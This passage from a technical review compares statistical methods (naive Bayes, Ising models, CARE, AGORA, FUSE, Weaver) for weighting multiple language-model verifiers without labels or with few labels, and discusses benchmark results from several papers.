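How strongly verifiers correlate depends on the verifiers and the questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, Lee and colleagues found two groups of positively correlated verifiers. One contained two weaker open models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, and the other contained gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini. Both groups include models from different developers, so choosing verifiers from several companies does not guarantee independence. Part of the correlation may come from the questions, because the calculation pooled all of them and a hard question can mislead several verifiers at once. On problems adapted from the International Mathematical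 Olympiad shortlist, correlations among nine verifiers were mild and all positive.

### When the largest group is wrong

A large group of similar models can make an agreement-based method worse than a simple vote. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) tested 13 language-model agents on multiple-choice questions. The agents answered the questions themselves rather than judging other models' responses, but the problem of combining their answers is the same. Six used the small model Llama 3.2 and were right on 43% to 49% of 160 questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. Four used Qwen2.5 and were right on 76% to 83%.

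Majority vote was right 62.4% of the time, and Dawid and Skene's method was right only 50.0% of the time. The method ranked the six Llama agents as the most reliable, although they were weak, and its answers matched their most common answer on 98.8% of questions. The same code beat majority vote on simulated agents that made independent mistakes, so the dependence between the real agents' mistakes caused the failure.

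Berti-Equille's remedy divides each agent's vote by the size of its group, so six agents built on one model count as one vote. This raised accuracy to about 72% without labels. Agents can be grouped by their base model, if it is known, or by how often they give the same answer. They can also be grouped by shared errors, but this requires a current estimate of the correct answers. When a wrong group forms the majority, that estimate matches the group's answers, so its members appear to have made no errors.

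This remedy can also do harm. In smaller pools drawn at random from the same agents on MMLU, it beat majority vote 98% of the time when the largest group was not the most accurate, with a median gain of 10 points. When the largest group was the most accurate, it lost to majority vote 84% of the time, with a median loss of 3 points. Berti-Equille tried two label-free statistics to distinguish these cases, and both were little better than chance across all four benchmarks.

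Labelling 20 MMLU questions did help. Picking the single agent that scored highest on them gave 80.5% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for the label-free remedy. The agents differed widely in accuracy, which made the best one easier to find than it would be among verifiers of similar quality.

### Modelling dependence between pairs of judges

Instead of discounting whole groups, Balasubramanian and colleagues model the dependence between each pair of judges. They use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. If *v*ⱼ is 1 when judge *j* approves and 0 when it rejects, the probability of a set of verdicts on a response with label *y* is:

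exp(sum of *h*ⱼ*v*ⱼ over judges + sum of *W*ⱼₖ*v*ⱼ*v*ₖ over pairs) / *Z*

The number *h*ⱼ sets how likely judge *j* is to approve when no other judge does. The coupling *W*ⱼₖ is how much judge *k*'s approval raises the log-odds that judge *j* approves. A coupling of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a negative coupling reduces them. The constant *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. If every coupling is zero, the model is naive Bayes.

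Both *h* and *W* can depend on whether the response is correct. Dividing the probability of the verdicts on a correct response by their probability on an incorrect one gives:

log-odds of being correct = constant + sum of (difference in *h*ⱼ) × *v*ⱼ + sum of (difference in *W*ⱼₖ) × *v*ⱼ*v*ₖ

If the couplings are the same for correct and incorrect responses, the last sum disappears and the best rule is again a weighted sum of verdicts. Unlike the naive Bayes weights, these weights account for overlap between verifiers. If the couplings depend on whether the response is correct, the best rule also gives a weight to each pair of approvals.

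In one of the paper's examples, judges 1 and 3 tend to agree, while judge 2 tends to differ from both. Judge 1 rejects a response, and judges 2 and 3 approve it. Naive Bayes, given each judge's true error rates, estimates a 97% probability that the response is correct. The true probability is 4%, because judge 1 rarely rejects a response that judge 3 approves, and when that happens and judge 2 also approves, the response is usually incorrect.

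The example is dramatic, but this set of verdicts occurs on only about 0.25% of responses. Across all eight possible sets of verdicts, the paper's probabilities give an accuracy of 86.2% for the Ising rule and 83.8% for naive Bayes.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that adding judges may not close such a gap. In one of their models, each judge is better than chance, but nearly all of them sometimes reject the same correct response. Naive Bayes treats this as overwhelming evidence that the response is incorrect. If 40% of responses are correct and nearly all judges reject a fifth of those, naive Bayes is wrong on 8% of all responses, even with unlimited judges. The best rule makes almost no errors, because in this model the judges are never quite as unanimous in rejecting an incorrect response. A developer would need good evidence before trusting a rule that treats near-unanimous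 rejection as a sign of correctness.

### Tests of the Ising model

The experiments used six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on three yes-or-no tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a summary is accurate. The table gives average accuracy over 20 trials.

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
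| Weighted vote assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Ising model, same couplings for both labels | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising model, separate couplings for each label | 90% | 79% | 68% |

Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted the models by EM on 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items per task. Computing *Z* requires summing a term for every possible set of verdicts, which is easy for six judges but involves 8.6 billion terms for 33. They avoid this by predicting each judge's verdict from the others', using one logistic regression per judge and label. They tuned the remaining settings by hand for the best performance, so a developer without labels may see smaller gains. None of the tasks involved choosing the best of several responses.

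### Can unlabelled verdicts determine the couplings?

The Ising model has many more unknowns than naive Bayes. Three verifiers can return eight combinations of verdicts, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. Naive Bayes has seven unknowns, but the Ising model has 10 with shared couplings and 13 with separate ones. With separate couplings, at least five verifiers are needed for the frequencies to provide as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. With 33 verifiers, the model with separate couplings has 1,123 unknowns, compared with 67 for naive Bayes.

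Having enough frequencies does not guarantee a unique answer. Judges may mostly approve or reject together because some responses are correct and others are not, or because the judges copy one another. Couplings can explain the agreement in either case. Balasubramanian and colleagues do not establish when their fitting procedure finds the right values.

Labels can resolve this ambiguity because they let a developer measure the correlation between two verifiers separately among correct and incorrect responses. With 100 independent labelled responses of one kind, each estimated correlation is typically off by about 0.1, which is accurate enough to find strong dependencies but too noisy to estimate 528 couplings well.

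If the couplings do not depend on the label, the developer does not need to estimate them. The best rule is then a weighted sum, and logistic regression can learn its 34 numbers from the labels. Couplings that differ by label would require adding a product for every pair of verifiers, which brings the total to 562 numbers. A small labelled set could be enough to estimate only a few of these products' weights, such as those for pairs with an obvious reason to err together.

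### Separating quality from a shared bias

CARE, the method of Zhao and colleagues, attributes dependence between judges' scores to hidden factors that affect many judges at once. One factor is the true quality of the response, and the others, called confounders, might be its length or style. Both versions of the method start with the precision matrix, which is the inverse of the table of covariances between judges' scores. If the scores follow bell curves, the entry for two judges is zero when, given all the other judges' scores, their scores are unrelated.

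CARE splits this matrix into two parts:

precision matrix = *S* − *L*

The matrix *S* contains direct links between pairs of judges, and most of its entries should be zero. The matrix *L* contains the effects of a few hidden factors, each of which can influence every judge. CARE searches for a split that fits the data closely, with a penalty for each extra link in *S* and each extra factor in *L*.

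The first version, CARE-SVD, assumes that the strongest factor in *L* is quality and weights each judge by its connection to that factor. This works if quality causes more of the shared variation in scores than any bias does. If most judges' scores depend more on length than on quality, CARE-SVD will reward length.

Even the right split does not determine the factors, because different mixtures of quality and length can produce the same *L*. Zhao and colleagues prove that the factors are identifiable if they are independent, differ in strength and affect the judges in orthogonal patterns. Two patterns are orthogonal if multiplying them judge by judge and adding the results gives zero. Suppose quality affects four judges equally, giving the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1). A style that two judges like and two dislike has the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), which is orthogonal to quality. A length bias in only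 two judges, (1, 1, 0, 0), is not orthogonal to quality, and a length bias that affects all four equally has the same pattern as quality.

This condition is hard for verifiers to meet, because they should all respond to quality and their biases may well point in the same direction. The proof allows small violations, but larger ones cause larger errors. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real data often violates the condition and suggest subtracting the other factors from the weights. In simulations, this helped when the patterns overlapped and did slight harm otherwise.

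The second version, CARE-Tensor, extends the triplet idea. It uses *S* to divide the judges into three groups with no strong links between them. Each response belongs to one of four hidden states, depending on whether it is good or bad and whether the confounder is present. If the groups are independent within each state and the four states produce sufficiently distinct scores, CARE-Tensor can use the average products of scores across the three groups to estimate how common each state is and how each judge scores responses in it. Halving the share of the rarest state quadruples the number of responses that the paper's guarantee requires.

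### How well does CARE work?

Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with 11 to 20 small judges on six yes-or-no or preference tasks. CivilComments is about toxic comments, and in the other tasks the judges pick which of two texts people preferred or considered safer. The table gives accuracy.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Plain average | Dawid and Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
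| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 55.1% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 69.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-Better | 70.1% | 72.6% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-Safer | 69.8% | 71.7% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 63.4% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summaries | 60.0% | 68.3% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat the plain average on all six datasets. CARE-SVD beat it on only three, and its mean accuracy was slightly lower than the plain average's. Dawid and Skene's method fell about 15 points below majority vote on the two PKU datasets, as we would expect if it had given more weight to judges because they made the same mistakes.

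CARE-SVD had the smallest error on each of six other datasets, where judges gave numerical ratings. The paper's headline 26.8% reduction in error is relative to majority vote on one dataset. The reduction was about 8% relative to the best alternative on that dataset.

Zhao and colleagues needed labels to get these results, because they chose the penalties using a validation set of 15% of the data. For a dataset of 5,000 examples, that is 750 labels.

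When Berti-Equille ran the released code on the 13 agents, some agents gave identical answers, which made the correlation matrix impossible to invert. The program found no solution in 341 of 520 attempts on MMLU and in every attempt on the other three benchmarks. After a small adjustment to the matrix, CARE-SVD scored 58.0% on MMLU, against 62.4% for majority vote, although the difference was not statistically significant. A developer should therefore merge agents with identical answers before using CARE.

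A few labels can serve a much simpler purpose in CARE than in logistic regression. CARE determines the factors from the unlabelled scores, so the labels only have to show which factor is quality. A correlation measured on 25 independent labels is typically off by about 0.2, so a factor whose correlation with correctness is 0.5 should usually stand out from one with no correlation. For CARE-Tensor, a developer could label some responses from each of the four states to learn which two contain the good ones. Labels used this way cannot separate factors that CARE has mixed together.

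### An error that every verifier shares

No weighting can separate two responses that receive the same scores. Suppose 40% of responses are correct and 15% contain a persuasive mistake that every verifier scores like a correct response. The verifiers reject the other 45%. Of the responses they accept, 40 / 55, or 73%, are correct. Changing the weights cannot raise this figure, and neither can adding 100 more verifiers that make the same error. Without labels, the developer would not see the problem, because the verdicts would fit a model in which 55% of responses are correct and every verifier is perfect.

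Real judges can come close to this. Zhao and colleagues used wrong answers containing stock phrases that earlier work had found to fool language-model judges. A majority of the judges approved 67% of the wrong answers containing the phrase "Thought process:". CARE-Tensor reduced this to zero, and for the word "Solution" it reduced the rate from 56% to 37%. This was possible only because the judges' scores on these answers still differed from their scores on correct ones. The test contained no correct responses, so a method that rejected everything would have had a perfect score.

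Developers can use labels to measure a shared error even when the labels cannot remove it. If the developer in the example labelled 40 of the responses that every verifier approves, about 11 would turn out to be wrong. To catch these mistakes, the developer needs evidence that the current verifiers lack, perhaps from running code or consulting a reliable source. A new verifier that approved every correct response and rejected half of the persuasive mistakes would raise the share of approved responses that are correct from 73% to 84%. However, a method that learns from agreement would rate this verifier as the worst of the group, because it would reject 14% of the responses that all the others approve.

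## How can verifiers be weighted with no labels at all?

A developer with no labels can always use the naive ensemble, which gives every verifier the same weight. Unequal weights have to be estimated from patterns in the verifiers' scores, and bad estimates can be worse than equal weights. Several well-known methods do worse than the naive ensemble on language-model verifiers, while FUSE usually does better.

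### When are equal weights already the best?

If verifiers are conditionally independent and all have the same true and false positive rates, naive Bayes gives them equal weights. Counting approvals is then the best possible rule, so labels can't improve it. The same holds for independent numerical scores if every verifier's scores follow the same two bell curves of equal spread, one for correct responses and one for incorrect ones.

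The 123 Olympiad problems that Lee and colleagues used come close to this case. Correlations between the nine verifiers were mild, and eight of the nine had similar balanced accuracies, only slightly above 0.5. The naive ensemble picked a correct response for 63.8% of the problems, compared with 59.7% for the best single verifier. FUSE matched the naive ensemble.

Repeated verdicts from one verifier also deserve equal weights, but averaging them helps little because it removes the randomness in the verdicts and leaves the verifier's systematic mistakes. Lee and colleagues use this to explain why Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that asking a strong verifier five times was typically no better than asking it once.

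### How many items do learned weights need?

Learned weights can help when verifiers differ in quality and there is enough data to measure the differences. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) calculates how much data this takes for LM judges that rate items such as summaries or translations. In the simplest version of the theory, a judge's reliability *r* is the correlation between its ratings and the items' true quality. If the judges' errors are independent, the best weight for each judge is proportional to *r* / (1 − *r*²).

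For five judges with reliabilities of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the best judge should have 4.7 times the weight of the worst. The squared correlation between the combined rating and true quality is 0.793 with the best weights and 0.744 with equal weights. Estimating the weights from *N* items loses some accuracy, but this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, while the loss from equal weights stays the same. According to the theory, estimated weights have a 50% chance of beating equal weights with 23 items and a 90% chance with 53. If the judges' reliabilities were half as spread out, about four times as many items would be needed.

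The AGORA method uses a model from educational testing, in which examiners differ in both leniency and reliability. The probability that a judge gives an item of quality *θ* a rating of at least *k* is:

1 / (1 + e^−(*αθ* − *β*ₖ))

The parameter *α* is the judge's reliability on this scale, and the thresholds *β*ₖ describe its leniency. AGORA estimates both by EM, without labels. When judges rate several aspects of an item, such as coherence and relevance, it also learns how these aspects are correlated.

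Ahn tested 100 random pools of five judges on news summaries (SummEval), dialogue responses (Topical-Chat) and translations (WMT22). The table gives the rank correlation with human ratings, using either 50 items or the whole benchmark.

| Method | SummEval, 50 | SummEval, all | Topical-Chat, 50 | Topical-Chat, all | WMT22, 50 | WMT22, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
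| Mean without the judge that agrees least with the others | 0.538 | 0.562 | 0.719 | 0.710 | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| Dawid and Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.450 | 0.439 |

AGORA beat the mean in at least 95% of the pools on every benchmark, even with 50 items, but the gains were small. On SummEval, dropping the judge that agreed least with the others achieved about three quarters of the gain. In simulations based on ten real pools per benchmark, AGORA began to beat the mean at between 10 and 25 items. With 25 real items, it beat the mean in 80% of these pools on SummEval, 90% on Topical-Chat and 40% on WMT22.

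The benefit was much larger when some judges gave random ratings. Ahn added eight such judges to pools of five or seven. On SummEval, the mean's correlation fell from 0.523 to 0.410, while AGORA's barely changed, from 0.550 to 0.548. Random judges are easy to detect because they don't agree with any other judge, whereas judges that share a bias agree with each other.

AGORA did better than Dawid and Skene's method partly because it uses the order of the rating scale. On a five-point scale, it estimates 5 numbers per judge, while theirs estimates 20. Ahn proves that this advantage disappears for yes-or-no verdicts. The experiments measured how well each method ordered items across a benchmark, so the break-even points may not apply to choosing among responses to one query.

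### Finding the class balance without labels

Weaver needs labels to estimate the class balance *p* because covariances alone give each verifier's *d* (its true positive rate minus its false positive rate) only up to a common factor. Parisi and colleagues don't need *p* because they use the *d* values themselves as weights, and a common factor doesn't change which response scores highest. These weights are close to the naive Bayes weights only when all the verifiers are close to chance. If a few verifiers are much better than the rest, they get too little weight.

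Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, instead recover *p* from the verdicts of three verifiers at a time. Write each verdict as 1 or 0 and subtract the verifier's overall approval rate *a*ᵢ. The average result is (1 − *p*)*d*ᵢ on correct responses and −*p* *d*ᵢ on incorrect ones. Now multiply the results for three verifiers and average over all responses. If the three are conditionally independent, we can multiply their averages within each label, so this third moment is:

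*T* = *p*(1 − *p*)³*d*₁*d*₂*d*₃ − (1 − *p*)*p*³*d*₁*d*₂*d*₃ = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*p*)*d*₁*d*₂*d*₃

Each covariance is *p*(1 − *p*) times the product of two of the differences. Dividing *T*² by all three covariances therefore cancels the differences and leaves a ratio that depends only on *p*:

*R* = *T*² / (cov₁₂ × cov₁₃ × cov₂₃) = (1 − 2*p*)² / (*p*(1 − *p*))

Since (1 − 2*p*)² equals 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), this rearranges to *p*(1 − *p*) = 1 / (4 + *R*).

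In the earlier three-verifier example, *T* is 0.00576 and the covariances are 0.072, 0.0576 and 0.048. This gives *R* = 0.167 and *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.24, so *p* is either 0.4 or 0.6. If the verifiers beat chance, a positive *T* means fewer than half of the responses are correct, so *p* is 0.4. The method uses the small difference, noted earlier, in how often all three verifiers approve together.

Such a small difference is hard to measure. With three verifiers and 500 independent responses, the estimate of *p* would typically be off by about 9 percentage points, compared with about 2 points if the 500 responses were labelled. Adding verifiers reduces the error because it creates more triplets, and Jaffe and colleagues fit all the triplets together. They also describe an alternative that tries many values of *p* and keeps the one that makes the full set of verdicts most probable. This was more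 accurate in their simulations, but it requires all the verifiers to be jointly conditionally independent, not just every group of three.

With *p* and the differences known, the formulas given earlier provide each verifier's error rates, which Jaffe and colleagues put into naive Bayes.

The FUSE paper appears to misprint two formulas. The specificity of verifier *i* should be 1 − *a*ᵢ + *p* *d*ᵢ, or 0.70 for verifier 1 in the example, but the paper has (1 − *p*)*d*ᵢ in place of *p* *d*ᵢ, which would give 0.82. The verifier's weight should be the logarithm of *t*ᵢ(1 − *f*ᵢ) / ((1 − *t*ᵢ)*f*ᵢ), or 3.04. The printed weight is the logarithm of *t*ᵢ(1 − *t*ᵢ) / (*f*ᵢ(1 − *f*ᵢ)), or −0.85, so the best verifier's approval would count against a response.

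### Older methods on language-model verifiers

Jaffe and colleagues tested their method on ordinary classifiers, each trained on its own random sample of 200 examples. On a dataset of telescope signals, their method's balanced accuracy was about two percentage points higher than with Parisi and colleagues' weights, and both methods clearly beat majority vote.

But this is the older label-free method mentioned earlier, which did worse than the naive ensemble in 7 of 10 settings when Lee and colleagues ran it on Saad-Falcon and colleagues' verifiers. Dependence between verifiers distorts both the estimated error rates and the output of the naive Bayes formula that uses them.

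Some older methods do allow for dependence. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) assumes that classifiers fall into groups whose members are noisy copies of one hidden source. If four classifiers *i*, *j*, *k* and *l* all belong to different groups, cov*ᵢⱼ* × cov*ₖₗ* should equal cov*ᵢₗ* × cov*ₖⱼ*. A pair that often violates this equation probably shares a source. The method uses these violations to form the groups, then estimates how reliable each source is. It cannot always tell a source from the truth, because classifiers that all copy one source produce the same verdicts as independent classifiers would if that source were the correct answer.

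A Gaussian mixture model instead treats the scores of correct and incorrect responses as two overlapping clouds of points, each with its own averages and correlations. It can represent positive and negative dependence between any pair of verifiers, but fitting it to 33 verifiers means estimating 1,189 parameters.

Lee and colleagues ran both these methods and Dawid and Skene's method on the same data. The table gives selection accuracy with 100 responses per query from the 8B and 70B Llama models.

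| Model and benchmark | Naive ensemble | Dawid and Skene | Grouped classifiers | Gaussian mixture | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, GPQA | 37.8% | 31.7% | 28.3% | 37.1% | 40.5% |
| 8B, GPQA Diamond | 38.4% | 33.0% | 32.8% | 41.8% | 42.7% |
| 8B, MATH500 | 75.2% | 55.1% | 68.0% | 67.3% | 83.9% |
| 8B, MMLU | 81.9% | 71.8% | 79.1% | 80.3% | 84.9% |
| 8B, MMLU Pro | 67.2% | 53.9% | 62.0% | 64.1% | 69.8% |
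| 70B, GPQA | 60.1% | 54.3% | 56.0% | 56.7% | 66.8% |
| 70B, GPQA Diamond | 57.6% | 52.4% | 56.1% | 54.1% | 64.4% |
| 70B, MATH500 | 92.4% | 81.2% | 86.9% | 87.3% | 92.8% |
| 70B, MMLU | 92.4% | 84.8% | 90.1% | 89.5% | 94.1% |
| 70B, MMLU Pro | 87.0% | 75.0% | 82.2% | 82.6% | 91.4% |

The older methods beat the naive ensemble in only one of 30 comparisons, with the Gaussian mixture on GPQA Diamond and the 8B model. Allowing for dependence helped, since the two older methods that do so usually beat Dawid and Skene's, but not enough to offset the difficulty of estimating the weights. FUSE beat the naive ensemble in all ten settings, by an average of 4.1 points.

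### How FUSE works

FUSE uses the moment equations of Jaffe and colleagues, but first changes the verdicts to fit the equations better. It turns each verifier's scores into binary verdicts with a threshold, and the choice of threshold affects how strongly the verdicts depend on one another. For example, two reward models might give their highest scores to different responses but reject the same mediocre ones.

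To choose thresholds without labels, FUSE needs a measure of dependence that it can compute from verdicts alone. If verifiers *i*, *j* and *k* are conditionally independent, dividing their third moment by the covariance of *i* and *j* gives:

*T*ᵢⱼₖ / covᵢⱼ = (1 − 2*p*)*d*ₖ

The right side depends on verifier *k* but not on *i* or *j*, so every pair should give the same ratio for a given *k*. FUSE calculates the variance of each verifier's ratios across pairs and adds up these variances. It then adjusts the thresholds one at a time to make the total as small as it can.

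Suppose 40% of responses are correct and verifier 4 has a *d* of 0.5. Its ratio should be 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for every pair of other verifiers. Now suppose verifiers 2 and 3 both approve 80% of correct responses and 30% of incorrect ones, but verifier 3 copies 30% of its verdicts from verifier 2. The ratio is still 0.10 for pairs that include verifier 1, but it falls to 0.036 for the pair of verifiers 2 and 3. This mismatch would lead FUSE to look for other thresholds.

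Next, FUSE uses the moment equations to estimate the class balance and the error rates of the binarised verifiers. It drops any verifier whose estimated balanced accuracy is below one half.

For each response, FUSE then uses naive Bayes to calculate the probability that it is correct, once for every possible trio of verifiers, and averages the results. In the three-verifier example, a response that verifiers 1 and 2 approve and verifier 3 rejects gets a probability of 0.70.

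Averaging over trios limits the damage from dependent verifiers. If ten of 33 verifiers were near-copies, ordinary naive Bayes would treat their verdicts as ten independent pieces of evidence, but only 21% of the trios would contain two or more of them. But the average can never be more confident than the most confident trio. If 33 independent verifiers like verifier 2 all approved a response, it would almost certainly be correct, yet the average probability would be only 0.93.

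In the last step, FUSE treats these averages as pseudo-labels, estimated probabilities that take the place of true labels, and fits a logistic regression to them. If *q* is a response's pseudo-label, FUSE chooses the weights that maximise:

sum over responses of (2*q* − 1) × predicted verdict

Here the predicted verdict is +1 for correct and −1 for incorrect. A response with a *q* of 0.9 adds 0.8 if the regression predicts it is correct and subtracts 0.8 otherwise, while a response with a *q* of 0.5 has no effect. FUSE returns the response that the fitted regression gives the highest probability.

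A developer could skip the regression and pick the response with the highest pseudo-label. Lee and colleagues argue that fitting a simple model smooths out errors in the pseudo-labels and lets the developer add other information about the responses. The regression also uses the verifiers' original scores, so it can separate responses whose binarised scores are identical.

### What FUSE still assumes

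FUSE's estimates rely on verifiers being approximately conditionally independent within trios, though not all together. Its measure can detect that this assumption fails but cannot confirm that it holds. For example, if half of all responses are correct and every verifier is equally accurate on correct and incorrect ones, all the ratios are zero, even if two verifiers copy each other. A mistake that every verifier misses would also go undetected, as with any method that learns only from the verdicts.

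FUSE also assumes that most verifiers beat chance. It drops verifiers that appear worse than chance, but this step relies on the same assumption, because FUSE uses the majority to identify them. If most verifiers preferred wrong responses, it would drop the good ones. The assumption may have been safer than usual on Saad-Falcon and colleagues' data, because they had already used labels to screen the reward models.

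### One query at a time or all together?

A developer can run FUSE separately on the responses to each query or pool the responses to all queries and learn one set of weights. On MATH500, each separate fit would use 100 responses, and the pooled fit would use 50,000.

Fitting weights separately for each query allows a verifier to have a high weight on an algebra question and a low one on a geometry question. It also avoids a problem with pooled data, where verifiers can seem to agree only because some queries are easier than others. But agreement can still be misleading within a single query if many responses share a wrong final answer that verifiers score highly.

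Lee and colleagues tested FUSE on a mixture of 100 questions from each of the five benchmarks. With the 8B model, FUSE picked a correct response for 64.4% of the questions, compared with 63.0% for the naive ensemble. With the 70B model, the figures were 81.8% and 79.4%. They attribute FUSE's advantage on varied questions to fitting each query separately, but report no results for a pooled version on the same mixture.

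The main drawback of separate fits is noise. With three verifiers and 100 responses, the estimated class balance would typically be off by about 20 percentage points. Using 33 verifiers would reduce this error, but their dependence on one another limits the improvement. The covariances also provide little information when nearly all responses to a query are correct or nearly all are wrong. This does little harm on an easy query, where almost any choice is right, but the choice matters much more on a hard query with five correct responses out of 100. In that case, I would compare the response selected using the separate fit with the one selected using a pooled fit before trusting it.

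## Which method picks more correct answers in direct comparisons?

No method is best on every test. In the largest direct comparison, logistic regression did best on responses from a 70B model, while FUSE and Weaver did best on responses from an 8B model. FUSE and Weaver had average accuracies within about 0.1 points of each other for both models. They beat the naive ensemble by about four points, a much smaller gain than some published claims suggest.

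### The same scores for every method

Lee and colleagues ran the methods on the verifier scores that Saad-Falcon and colleagues published. For each question, the data contain 100 responses from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and 100 from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Up to 33 verifiers, both LM judges and reward models, scored the 70B model's responses. About half as many, all reward models, scored the 8B model's responses.

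Weaver, logistic regression and naive Bayes received the labels for 5% of the questions in each benchmark, which is 25 questions for MATH500 and about 10 for GPQA Diamond. Lee and colleagues ran Weaver from its released code and wrote the other baselines themselves. If a method gave several responses the same top score, they credited the method with the share of those responses that were correct.

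The table gives selection accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the approximate standard error of one accuracy figure, the typical error from testing on a limited number of questions.

| Model and benchmark | Questions | Naive ensemble | Weaver | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes | FUSE | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, GPQA | 646 | 60.1 | 66.4 | 69.3 | 60.5 | 66.8 | 1.9 |
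| 70B, GPQA Diamond | 198 | 57.6 | 64.1 | 63.3 | 57.1 | 64.4 | 3.4 |
| 70B, MATH500 | 500 | 92.4 | 93.4 | 96.2 | 94.4 | 92.8 | 1.1 |
| 70B, MMLU | 719 | 92.4 | 94.9 | 93.1 | 93.7 | 94.1 | 0.9 |
| 70B, MMLU Pro | 500 | 87.0 | 90.2 | 91.8 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 1.3 |
| **70B, average** | | 77.9 | 81.8 | 82.7 | 79.4 | 81.9 | |
| 8B, GPQA | 646 | 37.8 | 47.1 | 35.9 | 37.6 | 40.5 | 1.9 |
| 8B, GPQA Diamond | 198 | 38.4 | 46.5 | 34.3 | 37.5 | 42.7 | 3.5 |
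| 8B, MATH500 | 500 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 88.0 | 80.8 | 83.9 | 1.8 |
| 8B, MMLU | 719 | 81.9 | 85.7 | 80.4 | 77.8 | 84.9 | 1.4 |
| 8B, MMLU Pro | 500 | 67.2 | 67.2 | 65.2 | 66.0 | 69.8 | 2.1 |
| **8B, average** | | 60.1 | 64.3 | 60.8 | 59.9 | 64.4 | |

GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA, so the averages count its questions twice. Without GPQA Diamond, FUSE's lead over Weaver for the 8B model grows from 0.1 to 1.1 points, and its lead over logistic regression shrinks from 3.6 to 2.4 points. For the 70B model, the order of the methods stays the same.

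### Which differences are larger than chance?

Two methods' totals differ only because of questions on which exactly one of them picks a correct response. If there are *d* such questions and neither method is really better, the totals will typically differ by about √*d*. Lee and colleagues do not report *d*, but it cannot exceed the two methods' combined number of errors.

On MATH500 with the 70B model, FUSE picked a wrong response for about 36 questions and logistic regression for about 19, so *d* is at most 55 and √*d* at most 7.4. Logistic regression's lead of 17 questions is more than twice √*d*, so it is probably not luck.

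FUSE's lead over Weaver on MATH500 with the 8B model is even clearer, at about 45 questions with √*d* at most 14. On GPQA with the same model, Weaver led FUSE by about 43 questions. There √*d* could be as high as 24, but it would be about 18 if the two methods' successes were independent. It is probably below 18, because both methods use the same scores and should often succeed on the same questions.

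Most of the other gaps between these three methods could be chance. Excluding GPQA Diamond, the standard error of the difference between two methods' averages is at most about 0.9 points for the 70B model and 1.3 for the 8B model. Logistic regression's 1.3-point lead over FUSE with the 70B model and FUSE's 1.1-point lead over Weaver with the 8B model are therefore too small to settle which method is better. But FUSE and Weaver both beat the naive ensemble by more than three points with each model, more than twice the standard error.

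These calculations don't account for chance in the choice of questions to label. The comparison has only one figure for each method on each benchmark, and logistic regression might have done noticeably better or worse with a different 25 labelled questions.

### Why the best method depends on the generator

Weighting verifiers equally should reduce selection accuracy more with the 8B model, because the verifiers varied more in quality on its responses. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the gap between the best and worst verifier averaged 37.1 points for the 8B model's responses and 29.3 points for the 70B model's.

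Lee and colleagues used all the labels to identify the single verifier with the highest balanced accuracy. With the 70B model, the naive ensemble beat this verifier on all five benchmarks, by 1.0 to 6.8 points, but with the 8B model, the single verifier beat the ensemble on four of the five, by up to 7.6 points (on MATH500). A developer using the 8B model's verifiers therefore had more to gain from weighting them well.

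With the 8B model, logistic regression beat the naive ensemble only on MATH500, by 12.8 points. It did 1.5 to 4.1 points worse on the other four benchmarks. With the 70B model, it beat the naive ensemble on all five.

Lucky guesses may explain this pattern. MATH500 requires a free-form answer, so a response with the right answer usually has sound reasoning. The other four benchmarks are multiple choice, and the 8B model's Pass@1 on GPQA, 28.3%, was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Many of its correct responses must have reached the right option through poor reasoning. If the reward models judge the reasoning, they will score these responses about the same as incorrect ones, and logistic regression will fit its weights mostly to noise. The 70B model guesses less, so the labels on its responses should be more informative. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but a developer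 could by having an expert label the reasoning as well as the final answer.

The lack of LM judges in the 8B data may also matter. A judge that works out the answer can reject a well-written response that picks the wrong option, but a reward model trained on people's preferences may not.

Naive Bayes was at a further disadvantage because Lee and colleagues gave it scores binarised at the median. With the 70B model, it still beat the naive ensemble by 1.5 points on average, and its 94.4% on MATH500 was higher than FUSE's or Weaver's result. With the 8B model, it gained 5.6 points on MATH500 but was no better than the naive ensemble overall.

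### Why FUSE and Weaver can tie on average and differ by nine points

FUSE and Weaver have nearly equal averages but differ widely on some benchmarks. With the 8B model, FUSE was 9.1 points better on MATH500, and Weaver was 6.6 points better on GPQA.

A likely reason for Weaver's poor result on MATH500 is that some of the verifiers depend on each other. The verifiers include process reward models, which score each step of a response. A developer can summarise these scores by their average, highest or lowest value. The verifier list for the 8B model contains six such summaries, from only three process reward models. Two summaries of the same model's scores act like partly copied verifiers, which can cause more errors in Weaver than in FUSE or logistic regression.

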